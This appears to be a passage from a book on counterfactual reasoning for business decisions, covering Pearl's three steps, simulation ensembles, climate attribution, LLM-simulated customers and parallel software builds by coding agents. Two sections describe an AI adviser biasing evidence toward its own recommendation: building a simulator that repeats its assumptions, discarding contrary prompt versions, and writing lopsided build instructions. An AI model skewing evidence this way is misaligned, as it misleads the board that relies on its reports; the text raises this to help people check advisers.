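Pearl's method for calculating a counterfactual with a model has three steps. The analyst infers from what happened the hidden conditions behind it (abduction), changes the decision in the model (action), and runs the model forward under those same conditions (prediction).

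Suppose the app company's analysts think that revenue in three years, in millions of dollars, will be 15 + M if the company sells to employers and 12 + 2M if it stays with consumers. M is the state of the market, which nobody observes directly. It is zero in a normal market and negative in a bad one, and it counts double if the company stays with consumers because they cancel faster than employers when money is short.

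The company sold to employers and earned 12 million, so according to the model, M must have been −3. If the analysts keep M at −3 and change the decision, revenue from consumers is 12 − 6, or 6 million. Switching to employers therefore gained the company 6 million.

A fresh forecast leaves out the first step and sets M to its average of zero. It gives 12 million for staying with consumers, so switching seems to have gained nothing. That figure is useful for judging the decision as of the day of the vote, but realised advantage depends on the market the company actually faced.

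The inference can go wrong if the model leaves out a hidden condition. Perhaps the market was normal and the company earned 3 million less than expected because it hired a poor sales director for the employer business. In that case, staying with consumers would have brought in 12 million after all. The company's revenue alone is not enough to tell whether the market or the sales director caused the shortfall. The revenue of other budgeting apps would help, since a bad market would have hurt them too.

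*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) measured how much the first step matters. In its set-up, an operator tells an AI agent in plain language how to configure a mobile-phone base station. The agent configures it and reports the resulting speeds and delays. The operator then asks what would have happened with a different instruction. The "real" network was a detailed computer emulation, so the researchers could rerun it with the same random events and get the true answer. They compared this answer with three estimates, two of which used a simplified simulator of the network.

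| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay | Share of 100 cases where its report was closest to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the hidden conditions, then simulate | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Run the "real" network afresh | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Run the simulator afresh | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

The simplified simulator, run with the inferred conditions, did better than the network itself run with new random events. This result relied on a language model to pick the closest report, but the simplified simulator also had smaller errors in speed and delay. The task was easier than the one a company would face, because the simulator had the same layout as the network it imitated.

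Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce a set of reports that has a chosen probability of containing a good enough one. This requires earlier cases in which the true counterfactual is known. They used 150 such cases, but the app company has none.

### A thousand runs of one model

Analysts never know the hidden conditions exactly, so they usually run an ensemble of simulations that differ in chance events, starting conditions or model. For the app company, they can run the simulations in pairs that share the same market and the same chance events. In one run the company sells to employers, and in the other it stays with consumers. Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018) point out in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling* that simulated runs can serve as counterfactuals for each other as long as the starting population is the same.

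Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, selling to employers leads by 4 million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 7 million. If the differences follow a bell curve, selling to employers comes out ahead in about 72% of the pairs.

Another 1,000 pairs would give a slightly different average lead. The sampling error is 7/√1000, or about 0.22 million. With 100,000 pairs it would be about 0.02 million, and a chart of the result would look extremely precise.

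Running more pairs makes the estimated lead more precise but does not correct errors in the model. Suppose the analysts assumed that employers renew their contracts more often than they really do, which adds 4 million to the lead in every pair. The true average lead is then zero, and selling to employers is better only 50% of the time.

The 72% also depends on how strongly the model correlates revenue under the two options. Suppose revenue has a standard deviation of 10 million under either option. The lead has a standard deviation of only 7 million because a market that is good for one option is usually good for the other. If the two revenues were uncorrelated, the lead's standard deviation would be 14 million and selling to employers would win 61% of the pairs, with the same average lead of 4 million. Data from companies that chose one option or the other could correct the average lead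 but not establish the correlation, for the same reason that the success rates in the imaginary trial of payments companies did not determine the four groups' shares.

### When small errors grow

Analysts often defend a model by showing that it reproduces the company's real history. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026), in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, tested how much confidence this justifies, using three well-known systems of equations. The Lorenz and Rössler systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two paths grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. The third, logistic growth, is stable and describes a population that grows until it reaches a limit.

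For each system, the researchers generated a "real" history with random disturbances and measurement errors. They then took the position of an analyst who knows the equations but sees only the noisy measurements. They estimated the hidden states, parameters and disturbances with a particle filter, which follows many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that match the measurements.

Next they changed the starting point and ran the equations forward with the estimated disturbances. In the chaotic systems they raised one variable from 1 to 1.0001, and in the logistic system they raised the starting value from 10 to 20. They did this with the true parameters, their best estimates, and values drawn from the range the measurements allowed.

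The reconstructed real history matched the measurements well in all three systems. In the chaotic ones, the counterfactual paths started close to the correct path and then diverged from it, even with the true parameters. For the Lorenz system, they diverged at around step 500 with the true parameters, step 300 with the best estimates and step 10 with values drawn from the range.

A model that fits the real history can still fail on the alternative. If its estimate of the real path drifts, the next measurement corrects it, but nobody can measure the path that did not happen, so errors there accumulate. An error that doubles every month, for example, grows ten-thousandfold in a little over 13 months.

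In the logistic system, the counterfactual paths stayed close to the correct one when the parameters were exact or slightly wrong. Parameter values drawn from the range gave more scattered paths, but these had settled by about step 1,000 and their errors stayed modest. The population approaches the same limit wherever it starts, so early errors shrink over time.

The experiments exaggerate the failure because the "correct" path contains no random disturbances, while the estimated paths do. In a chaotic system, the two would separate even if the researchers had inferred every disturbance perfectly. A fairer test would have kept the original disturbances in both. Even then, any error in the inferred conditions would grow in the same way, so a close fit to the real history would not validate the simulated one.

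Nobody knows which of these systems a company resembles. The payments company's outages may be fairly stable if engineers repair each fault and it has few lasting effects. The app company may be less stable, because a small early lead can attract investors and users, who then attract more. Its analysts can at least change the model's starting values slightly and see whether the better option changes. If it does, the model cannot support a conclusion about this company. Even if it doesn't, the company itself may be more sensitive to small changes than the model is.

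Aalaila and colleagues leave open whether a coarser description would be more reliable than a detailed path. In weather forecasting, it often is. Forecasters can estimate how often hot summers will occur, even though they can't predict the temperature on a given day a year from now.

### The weather without warming

Extreme event attribution studies how much human-caused climate change influenced a particular heatwave, flood or storm. Simulated alternatives work best here because the models rest on known physics and forecasters can test them on many events.

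Bellprat, Guemas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution*, explain how a probability can apply to a unique event. Exactly the same weather never happens twice, so researchers define a class of events, such as all summers at least as hot as the one that occurred. They run many simulations of the actual climate and of a climate without human influence, then count how often such a summer appears in each. If it appears in 8% of the runs with human influence and 1% of those without, human influence made such a summer eight times as likely. The "fraction of attributable risk" is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%.

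*Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* by Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024) is the closest match to Pearl's three steps. It examines a single event, the June 2021 heatwave in the north-west of the United States and the south-west of Canada, which broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6°C. Some statistical models implied that such temperatures were impossible, but a European forecasting centre had predicted the heatwave more than a week ahead.

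The researchers reran that centre's forecasts, starting from the weather observed on dates between three days and about two months before the heatwave. They lowered the carbon dioxide in the model from 420 to 285 parts per million, removed the estimated human influence from the oceans and sea ice, and ran the forecasts again. The heatwave still developed, but they estimate it would have been about 1.3°C cooler. Human influence made a heatwave this hot at least eight times more likely, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 50.

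Weather is chaotic, so any change to the starting conditions might have produced different weather by chance, which could have spoiled the comparison. To check for this, Leach and colleagues also ran a warmer future climate. The heatwave remained about as predictable in the cooler and warmer runs as in the original forecast, and temperature and moisture changed in the directions physics would suggest. However, they used only one forecasting model and left the land surface unchanged. They also had to scale up their results because the air had too little time to adjust fully to the cooler oceans.

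The result is a change in probability, so it does not settle whether this heatwave would have happened without warming. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) connects such figures to the probability of necessary causation, which is the chance that an event would not have happened without its cause, given that both occurred. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, this chance is at least 87.5% for an eightfold increase, if nothing else distorts the comparison. It is at least 50% for a twofold increase and at least 98% for a fiftyfold increase, the two ends of the uncertainty range. Business options seldom change the probability of an outcome this much. In the imaginary trial of payments companies, the same calculation gave only 17%.

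Weather models also make errors that more runs do not fix. Bellprat and colleagues compared simulated probabilities with 51 years of observations. When a reliable model puts the chance of a hot summer at 20%, hot summers follow in about 20% of those cases. In several regions, especially central Africa, the simulated summers varied too little and observed summers fell outside the simulated range too often. At one location in Sudan, this error made human influence look responsible for almost all of the risk. The problem persisted with an ensemble of 100 runs and with a set of four models.

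Correcting the simulations with observations reduced the share of risk due to human influence in many regions and raised it in others, including central Europe. But the correction could adjust the long-term trend only in simulations of the actual climate, because there are no observations from a world without warming.

Researchers can also check attribution estimates against later weather. *Verification of extreme event attribution* compares estimates based on the years 1961 to 2005 with what happened from 2006 to 2017, and shows that the estimates often understated the influence of warming, especially on record heat and rain.

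World Weather Attribution, a group that specialises in attribution studies, often uses several climate models and excludes those that match observations poorly, according to *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023). The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports that confidence in attribution is highest for extreme heat and cold and lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on small-scale processes that most global models do not simulate.

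A company's future is more like a tornado in this respect. The app company's revenue depends on individual rivals, hires and contracts, and modelers can't use physical laws to predict how these will behave. Weather forecasters can also check their models every day, while the app company changes strategy perhaps once in ten years.

### Whether computed histories can correct experts

The political scientist Ian Lustick proposes using computers to generate large numbers of alternative histories. He has argued that such simulation can reduce both the biases that Tetlock found in experts' counterfactual judgments and the problem that history happens only once. Tetlock had thought the approach promising in theory but impractical, and Lustick thinks that was a mistake.

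Simulation helps with some of the experts' biases. The probabilities in an ensemble of simulations always add up to 100%, unlike the probabilities specialists gave when they judged the possible endings of the missile crisis one at a time. An engineer who thinks the tidying project would have failed has to write down how often the company cuts budgets and how many faults a rewrite introduces. A colleague who disagrees can change one of those numbers and run the simulation again.

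Simulation helps less with the fact that history happens once. If an engineer builds a model on the belief that large programs always decay, the program will decay in every run. The conservatives and liberals who disagreed about what the Soviet Union would have done without Reagan could each have built a model that matched the record up to 1991, and the two models could still have given different answers to that question. Political and commercial models start with much less knowledge than the models of chaotic systems, which went wrong even with the correct equations, or the weather ensembles, which were overconfident despite decades of research.

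Simulation is therefore more useful for finding out why experts disagree than for deciding who is right. The payments company could ask one engineer from each side to build a model, then have them swap assumptions one at a time. If the results change only when they swap their estimates of how many faults tidying would have removed, the reviewers know to look for evidence about that number.

### Customers played by language models

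Researchers have long simulated markets in detail with agent-based models, in which many simulated people or companies act and respond to each other, following rules that a programmer has to write. Arnold and colleagues note that such models rely more on theory than on data, which suits questions where data are scarce but makes the answers harder to check.

With a language model, a researcher can simulate customers without writing rules for their behavior. The researcher describes a customer, shows the model an offer and asks what that customer would do. *EconSimulacra* (2026) uses such agents to simulate a local economy down to the sales of a pizza shop. The app company could create a thousand imaginary personnel managers and ask each whether they would buy a budgeting app for their staff.

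Some tests of these methods have gone well. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the effects on real people at about 0.85 to 0.94. A high correlation means that the predicted effects tended to be larger where the real effects were larger, but predictions that were all three times too large would have the same correlation.

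In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing tests from a large online shop. In each test, the shop had randomly shown each customer one of two designs and counted the clicks. They gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part and asked whether each would click. Every simulated customer saw both designs, which is impossible in a real test, and this made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller.

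As with the thousand paired runs, the total error consisted of the error from simulating only some customers and the error that would remain if all customers were simulated. The second part was large, and the average error was several times the size of a typical real effect.

The simulator picked the better design in 70% of the tests, but it tended to favour new designs, and always choosing the new design would have been right 57% of the time. The real tests were also so noisy that two runs of the same test would agree on the better design only about 69% of the time. On a measure that accounts for this uncertainty, the simulator scored 0.70, less than the 0.75 it would have scored by giving every design a 50% chance. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulator can identify the better design.

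Much of the error in size could be corrected by first simulating a period before each test and comparing the simulated customers with the real ones. In the 16 tests where this was tried, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. The app company could do the same for its consumers, whose past behaviour it knows, but it has no such records for employers because it had never sold to them.

Uncorrected simulations can also understate effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) used a public archive of tests by the website Upworthy and found that uncorrected language-model answers gave only 39% of the effect on real people. Correcting them with human data closed the gap. Since the error can go either way, a board cannot correct for it by discounting every simulated effect by a fixed amount.

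### Realistic people and wrong effects

Developers often check a simulator by asking whether its people behave realistically. A simulator can pass this check and still get the effect of a decision wrong, for the same reason that one with a good fit to history can. Suppose real people score 50 on a survey without a message and 52 after reading it. A simulator that gives 51 both times is within one point of the real scores but misses the two-point effect, while one that gives 60 and 62 is ten points off each time but gets the effect right.

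Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same gap between predicting individual answers and estimating treatment effects. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small, older language models predicted individual answers with errors only 7% larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors in estimating the effects were more than twice as large as the regressions'.

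When the researchers added examples from similar people to the prompt, the models gave the most realistic answers, but the error in the estimated effects increased in 8 of 9 comparisons. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory reduced that error in 8 of 9 comparisons, although it did not consistently make the answers more realistic. A developer who had only the realism scores would therefore have chosen the version that usually made the effect estimates less accurate.

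Simulating particular people is harder still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models given detailed information about real people. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those people's own answers, and were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without the personal details. Simulating the app company's main rival would require imitating one particular person, its chief executive.

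When simulated people interact, small choices by the researcher can have large effects, and it is hard to predict which choices will matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Both players received the same description of their character, either as a paragraph or as a list of points. In GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. It changed cooperation by about 36 points in one other model and about 1 point in another. Changing how the game's history was presented to the models had little effect.

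The results of a simulated market also depend on its trading rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only these rules, while keeping the same agents and possible gains from trade, altered the results about as much as large differences between families of models. Markets that collected all the bids and settled them together achieved 88.6% of the possible gains, compared with about two thirds when one side posted its prices. Real markets may also depend on their rules, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But the app company would have to know how employers buy software to choose the right rules.

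Simulations of whole markets have been tested less than simulated clicks. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) says that developers of language-model societies rarely check them against economic statistics. Some do compare general patterns. *AIvilization v0* (2026), for example, checks whether its market has features of real ones, such as clusters of large price changes. But many different models can reproduce such a pattern, and they may predict different effects from the same change of strategy.

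Most of these studies also concern quick responses to a message or a design. A change of strategy takes years, rivals respond to it, and evaluators don't have thousands of earlier trials they can use to correct the simulated result.

### When the adviser builds the simulator

An AI that recommended selling to employers can also write a simulation of that choice in an afternoon. If it made the recommendation because it expected nine out of ten employers to renew their contracts, it will probably use the same renewal rate in the simulation. The result will then repeat the recommendation, and the board may mistake it for a second piece of evidence.

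A favourable result is weaker evidence the more often it would appear if the advice were wrong. Suppose the board thinks there is a 60% chance that selling to employers is better. An independent simulator would favour employers 80% of the time if they are the better choice and 30% of the time if they are not. A favourable result then raises the board's estimate from 60% to 80%. The AI's own simulator shares the AI's assumptions, so it would favour employers 95% of the time if they are better and 90% of the time if they are not. A favourable result from this simulator would raise the estimate from 60% to only 61%.

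Tuning can also bias the results even if nobody intends to mislead. If changing a paragraph into a list can move a result by 76 points, an AI that tries twenty versions will probably find one that supports its advice. It may discard the others as unrealistic because they contradict what it expected. The board should therefore see the results of every version.

The company can make the simulation more independent by giving the task to people or a different AI without telling them which option the first AI recommended. They should finalize the settings before comparing the options. A different AI may have learned from the same articles about successful companies, so someone should also check the main assumptions against outside data, such as the renewal rates of other firms that sell to employers.

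A placebo test can catch some of the remaining errors. The analysts describe the same strategy in two ways and simulate each description as if it were a separate option. Any consistent gap between the results comes from the wording. If that gap is as large as the supposed advantage of selling to employers, the simulation gives the board no reason to prefer either strategy.

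## Building or running more than one option

A company can sometimes build the rejected software option instead of simulating it. On the day of the decision, the payments company could copy its single program, have one team split the copy and another tidy the original, and compare how the two versions behave. Holland's scientific solution needs two units that would respond alike. Two copies of a program meet that condition better than any two companies could, though the teams working on them may differ.

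Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and test code with little supervision, have made such duplicates much cheaper. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, paid four companies a total of about 130,000 euros to each build the same small system. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had agents add 60 business rules to an existing web application, one after another, and repeated this 100 times. Each run cost about $86 in computing at list prices. The two jobs are not equivalent, but at that price a company can afford to build an option it doesn't intend to use.

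### One specification, four systems

Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, wanted a web-based system to track its studies of software engineering. Anda and colleagues sent the specification to 81 consultancies, and 35 submitted bids. Relative to their average, the bid prices varied about three times as much as those for Norwegian road projects of similar cost.

The researchers hired four of the companies, and each built the whole system independently. Every team had two developers and a project manager. The developers had similar training and experience, used Java and similar tools, and dealt with the customer through the same issue tracker. The projects ran at the same time, so that Simula could not learn from one and become a better customer for the next.

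Anda and colleagues measured how reproducible an outcome was by dividing its mean by its standard deviation. If four projects take 100 days on average, a standard deviation of 10 days gives a result of 10, and a standard deviation of 50 days gives 2. They classed values below 2.5 as low, values from 2.5 up to 7 as medium, and higher values as high, and acknowledged that these cut-offs rested partly on common sense.

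| Outcome | Reproducibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | High | All four finished late, but their total times were similar |
| Customer's own working hours | Medium | 85 to 155 hours |
| Delay beyond the agreed date | Low | One project ran 58% over, while the researchers rated another's delay as good |
| Usability | High, or medium by the stated cut-offs | Scores of 84, 86, 113 and 117 |
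| Reliability | Low | Defect scores, weighted by severity, from 10 to 31 |
| Maintainability | Low | Two systems rated good and two poor |

Anda and colleagues call usability highly reproducible, but their figures give it a value of about 5.9, which is medium on their own scale.

Price was a poor guide to quality. One company had underestimated the work so badly that its project manager was tempted to cancel. The company still finished the work to its usual standard to protect its reputation, and the researchers rated its system good for reliability, usability and maintainability. Another company had more money and paid more attention to design, but produced something too complicated for the job. Its developers worked part-time in different offices and followed a design method from a textbook, possibly because they thought the customer expected it.

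The differences between the four systems were not purely due to chance, because the researchers deliberately chose companies with different prices and plans. The most expensive company charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest. Two of the four systems also turned out roughly as the researchers had expected. But a payments company that hired one team to split its program and another to tidy it would face the same difficulty. Even if both teams had the same requirements, size and technology, a difference in their results could come from an underestimated budget or a textbook method rather than from splitting the program.

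### What one build of each can show

Suppose the payments company builds each design three times and records what each build costs to maintain for a year, in thousands of dollars.

| Design | Cost of each build | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, split | 40, 55, 70 | 55 | 15 |
| B, tidied | 50, 60, 85 | 65 | 18 |

Splitting is cheaper by 10 on average. The standard error of that difference, the typical size of its chance error, is √(15²/3 + 18²/3), or about 13.5. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so these six builds don't establish which design is cheaper.

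Building each design only once would give even weaker evidence. A split build can be paired with a tidied one in nine ways, and the tidied build is cheaper in three of them (50 against 55, 50 against 70 and 60 against 70). So even if splitting is cheaper by 10 on average, a company that built each design once would have about a one-in-three chance of concluding the opposite. With this much variation, it would need 22 builds of each design to bring the standard error down to 5, half the difference.

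The averages help the company choose a design, but it will run only one build. If its actual split program costs 70 to maintain, then splitting lost 20, lost 10 or gained 15, depending on which of the three tidied builds it would have got. Building the alternative several times gives a range for the realised advantage, whereas building it once gives a single figure that makes the advantage seem more certain than it is.

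Builds vary even when the same AI produces all of them. In the simplest version of Sagenschneider's experiment, ten runs used the same starting code, model, instructions and 60 rules. Over the last 12 rules, three runs never passed all the tests for the rules added so far, while two passed them all at least 80% of the time. Another ten runs, which started from a version of the application with a different architecture, produced the same counts.

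Repeated builds can also share mistakes. Anda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 27 students each wrote their own version of a small program. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their faults were independent, and several students had made the same logical errors. Ten builds by one AI model may be at least as alike. If all ten tidied programs contain the same fault, the company will underestimate how well a different team might have done.

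### The same later work from two starting points

The drawbacks of an architecture mostly appear later, when someone has to change it. In a paired run, two continuations begin from the same or matched starting points and differ only in the decision under study. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used this design to test whether an agent's changes to a program make later work on it harder.

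The study uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. In one version of each sequence, the agent makes all three changes, building on its own earlier work. In the other version, the agent makes the second and third changes, each to code in which the project's human developers had made all the earlier changes. Both versions use the same instructions, model, limits on the agent's work and tests, which the agent never sees. The agent starts each task with no memory of the previous one, so earlier choices can affect it only through the code.

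Without the second version, researchers couldn't tell whether an agent failed at the third change because the task was hard or because the agent's own earlier code was bad. The task's difficulty is the same from both starting points, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one result from the other.

Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts, one starting from the developers' code and the other from the agent's own earlier work. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% from the developers' code and 19.6% from the agents' own. By this stricter standard, 346 pairs succeeded only from the developers' code and 66 only from the agents' code. The other 1,584 pairs had the same result on both sides, so the difference is (346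 − 66)/1,996, or 14.0 percentage points.

An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance, so a single pair proves little. The first change gave Pan and colleagues a natural placebo test, because both versions start from identical code and any gap between them is due to chance. The gap was 1.8 points, in the opposite direction to the loss at later changes.

Most of the loss came from faults that the agents had already introduced or left in place. In 68% of the pairs, the code the agent inherited was already failing at least one test for an earlier change when the new task began. Only 1.9% of those tasks ended with every test passing. This is partly because nobody had asked the agents to repair the old failures, but they were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task.

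The disadvantage was no longer measurable where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. The agents did 2.7 points better from their own code than from the developers', with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. This comparison excludes tasks that the earlier changes had already completed and a few that could not be checked.

The cases in this group, in which the agent had done well so far, were easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents passed all the tests in 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the cases in which their own code had failed earlier tests. The comparison within the group is still fair, because it uses the same tasks on both sides. But it doesn't prove that repairing an agent's code until it passes the tests would remove the disadvantage in the harder cases.

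An average near zero can also hide harm in individual cases. One project needed updating for a new version of Python. The developer defined replacements for some outdated names once, for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next, so an evaluation that stopped there would have rated them equal. The project then added code that relied on the developer's file-wide definitions, and at the third change the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

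### Why a similar experiment disagreed

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion with a similar method, which they call CodeThread. They start with a real program, delete the contents of some functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and ask an agent to rewrite them from a description. They keep a case only if the new code passes the existing tests and has not already solved the next task. The same agent then attempts that next task twice, once on the original human code and once on the agent's rewrite.

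Patel and colleagues tested four models on four sets of tasks, which gave 16 comparisons. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of them. The largest fall was from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0%. They concluded that agent code is generally less maintainable, although all of it had passed the existing tests. Pan and colleagues had found no disadvantage in code that passed the earlier tests.

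Gaps in the tests may explain part of this. When a value is missing, the human version of a function might stop with an error, while the agent's version fills in a default without reporting the problem. The existing tests may never try a missing value, but the next task may depend on how the function handles one. Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which one version led to success and the other to failure. When the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high. However, among 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's rewrite behaved differently, an AI judge traced the failed test to that difference in only about a fifth.

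The tasks also differed in how closely they were linked. CodeThread's next task usually involves the functions the agent has just rewritten, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks used by Pan and colleagues had no functional connection to the earlier changes. Their tasks were also small, and developers typically changed 17 lines in one file. The largest fall in CodeThread was on a set of tasks in which developers changed an average of about five files and eleven functions. Across the four models, the average loss on that set was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for restructuring existing code.

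Patel and colleagues used older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They ran each case once from each starting point, without a placebo comparison from identical code, and one of the four sets had only 16 tasks on which all the models could be compared. The larger and more closely connected tasks are probably the main reason for the disagreement, since CodeThread's own losses tend to be greater on bigger jobs, but nobody has tested this by changing these features one at a time.

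Both groups found that standard measures of the inherited code's complexity barely predicted which version would cause trouble. The payments company would learn more by running every old test after each change and adding tests for awkward cases, such as a bank that sends no reply. It should test the split program and the tidied one in the same way, because a program with fewer tests may appear to have fewer faults.

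### The wording of the prompt

The experiments by Pan, Patel and their colleagues compare code by different authors. Sagenschneider's experiment is closer to the payments company's decision because it compares different architectures, using two versions of an application for a veterinary clinic. In the version built with Spring, a common framework, an agent can add each new rule to one central block of code. In the version built with OfficeFloor, with which Sagenschneider is affiliated, each rule becomes a separate small function connected to the others.

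The agents received the same 60 rules under five conditions. Some received only the request for each rule. Others also received an automatic quality check, the formula that would score the code's structure, or a paragraph asking for well-structured code. In the fifth condition, a second AI reviewed each change and the agent responded to the review.

With the bare request, 34% of all changes to the Spring version fell in a single file. Adding the scoring formula to the prompt reduced this to 12%, close to the 11% for the OfficeFloor version with no special instructions. The change of wording therefore moved Spring most of the way to OfficeFloor's structure. The other prompts and the automatic check hardly affected how OfficeFloor's code was spread out, but the AI reviewer raised its single-file share from 11% to 15%.

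The instructions also changed which architecture looked more reliable. Over the last 12 rules, the table shows how often the program passed the tests for every rule added by that point.

| Instruction | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 27% | 33% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 11% | 5% |
| Automatic quality check | 31% | 17% |
| Given the scoring formula | 3% | 28% |
| Reviewed by a second AI | 3% | 13% |

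Ten runs per figure are too few to trust the smaller gaps, given how much the runs differed. But a company that tried only one of these instructions could have favoured either architecture, depending on which one it tried. In every condition, at least 98% of changes correctly implemented the rule they were meant to add. Most failures occurred because agents broke earlier rules while adding new ones.

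Spreading the code out brought no overall benefit within 60 changes. On average, each change cost 15 cents less and took 48 seconds less in the Spring version, and an AI that had not seen the code before could work out slightly more of the rules from it. Sagenschneider reports these results even though they favor Spring over OfficeFloor, and cannot tell whether a longer experiment would have reversed them.

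Prompts matter even more when an agent builds a system from scratch. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes three trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a list of features and three in which it also received guidance on architecture. Without the guidance, it built a working system with all the requested functions, but put everything in one flat structure with a shared data store. The average quality score was 5.08 without guidance and 8.42 with it. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the score includes how well the system follows an architecture that the shorter prompt never mentioned. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems built with AI, also found that working prototypes appeared quickly, but that vague prompts often led to code that was incomplete as a whole even though each part was correct.

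A parallel build is easy to rig, even by accident. The AI that recommended splitting may write three pages of instructions for the split and one sentence for the tidying. The split will then probably look better because the company has compared two prompts rather than two designs. An engineer who favours tidying should write the instructions for that option, with the same length limit and the same budget for agents. The company should also try several wordings of each set of instructions. If the better design changes with the wording, the result is only weak evidence about the designs.

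### What a copy of the program leaves out

With those precautions, the payments company could run a useful comparison. It would copy the program as it stood on the day of the decision, have agents build each option several times, and give every build the same list of later changes. It would then send recorded customer requests through all the builds, cause the same faults in each, and measure how long payments stopped.

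The list of changes could decide the result, because separate services suit changes that affect only refunds, while a single program suits changes that affect everything at once. To avoid choosing a list that favours one side, the company can use the requests its staff made after the decision, in their original order. Even these may favour the split, since people tend to ask for things that the current system makes easy.

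The published experiments are also short. Patel and colleagues followed two steps, Pan and colleagues three changes and Sagenschneider 60, while a payments program may go through hundreds of changes in two years. The effects may grow with time. Pan and colleagues found that the penalty for inheriting the agent's own code rose from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, though two measurements are not enough to establish a trend.

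Hidden tests reveal less about a program than years of use would. They can check whether it calculates a refund correctly, but not how it behaves when a bank responds slowly on the busiest shopping day of the year. Replaying recorded requests is more realistic, but the duplicate program cannot charge customers' cards a second time, so it has to use a simulated bank that produces only the failures someone has built into it. Real customers also react to failures, for instance by pressing the button again, and a recording made with one program does not include how they would have reacted to the other.

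The company can't duplicate its staff either. The length of an outage depends on how quickly tired engineers find the fault at night, and they know the program they work on every day much better than a spare copy. If agents repair the spare copy, the company learns how long agents take, not how long its engineers would. A parallel build can give good evidence about parts of the decision, such as the cost of a typical change or whether a fault in refunds stops all payments, but much weaker evidence about the 35 hours of outage the company counted at the end.

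### Pilots and staged launches

The app company can try part of the new strategy in part of the market, but it cannot sell to employers in one copy of the market and to consumers in another.

Suppose a company earns 1 million dollars a year in each of ten regions. It spends a year selling to employers in one region while the other nine continue as before. Revenue rises to 1.3 million in the pilot region and to an average of 1.1 million elsewhere. The difference in growth suggests that the pilot added 200,000 dollars. But if growth in the other nine regions ranged from nothing to 400,000, the pilot region's 300,000 is within the range that occurred without the pilot. Even if the pilot region had grown the most, a placebo test with ten regions could not give a p-value below 1/10.

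Multiplying the gain by ten to predict a national gain of 2 million would also be risky. The company probably gave the pilot its best salespeople, and it can't send them to ten regions at once. Rivals may ignore a pilot in one region but cut their prices in response to a national rollout. An employer with offices in several regions may sign a contract in the pilot region and give the app to staff everywhere, which raises revenue in the regions used for comparison. Above all, the company kept its consumer business during the pilot, whereas the board is voting on whether to give that business up.

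In a staged launch, the company introduces the strategy in a few regions at a time until every region has it. It could start in two regions each quarter and draw lots for the order, rather than beginning with the most promising ones. It would then compare the regions that have switched with those that haven't yet. This works better than a single pilot because several regions switch and the order is random. But the last two regions switch a year after the first two, which leaves no regions for comparison after that, so the company can't use this method to measure the strategy's effect on revenue after three years, which is what the board wants to know.

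The company could extend the comparison by keeping the consumer app in two regions for the full three years. But most of the engineers would have stopped working on the app, and the company would now be advertising to employers, so the switch itself would cause part of any fall in revenue there. The two regions would show how a neglected consumer business performs inside a company that chose A. That is likely to be worse than Y(B), the result of a whole company committed to consumers, which would make the switch look better than it was.

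Pilots are more useful before the vote than after it, because the board can still change its mind. A few months of selling can show whether employers will sign a contract at the planned price and how many of their staff open the app. Running a pilot first is also a third option, besides switching or staying. It delays a good strategy and warns rivals, but it limits the loss from a bad one. An AI that was asked only whether to switch or stay may not have considered a pilot, so the board should ask for a forecast of that option too.

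## Judging the adviser over many decisions

A pilot tests the strategy but reveals little about the AI that recommended it. To judge the AI, the app company's board needs to know how companies fare when they follow its advice rather than that of a consultant or their own staff.

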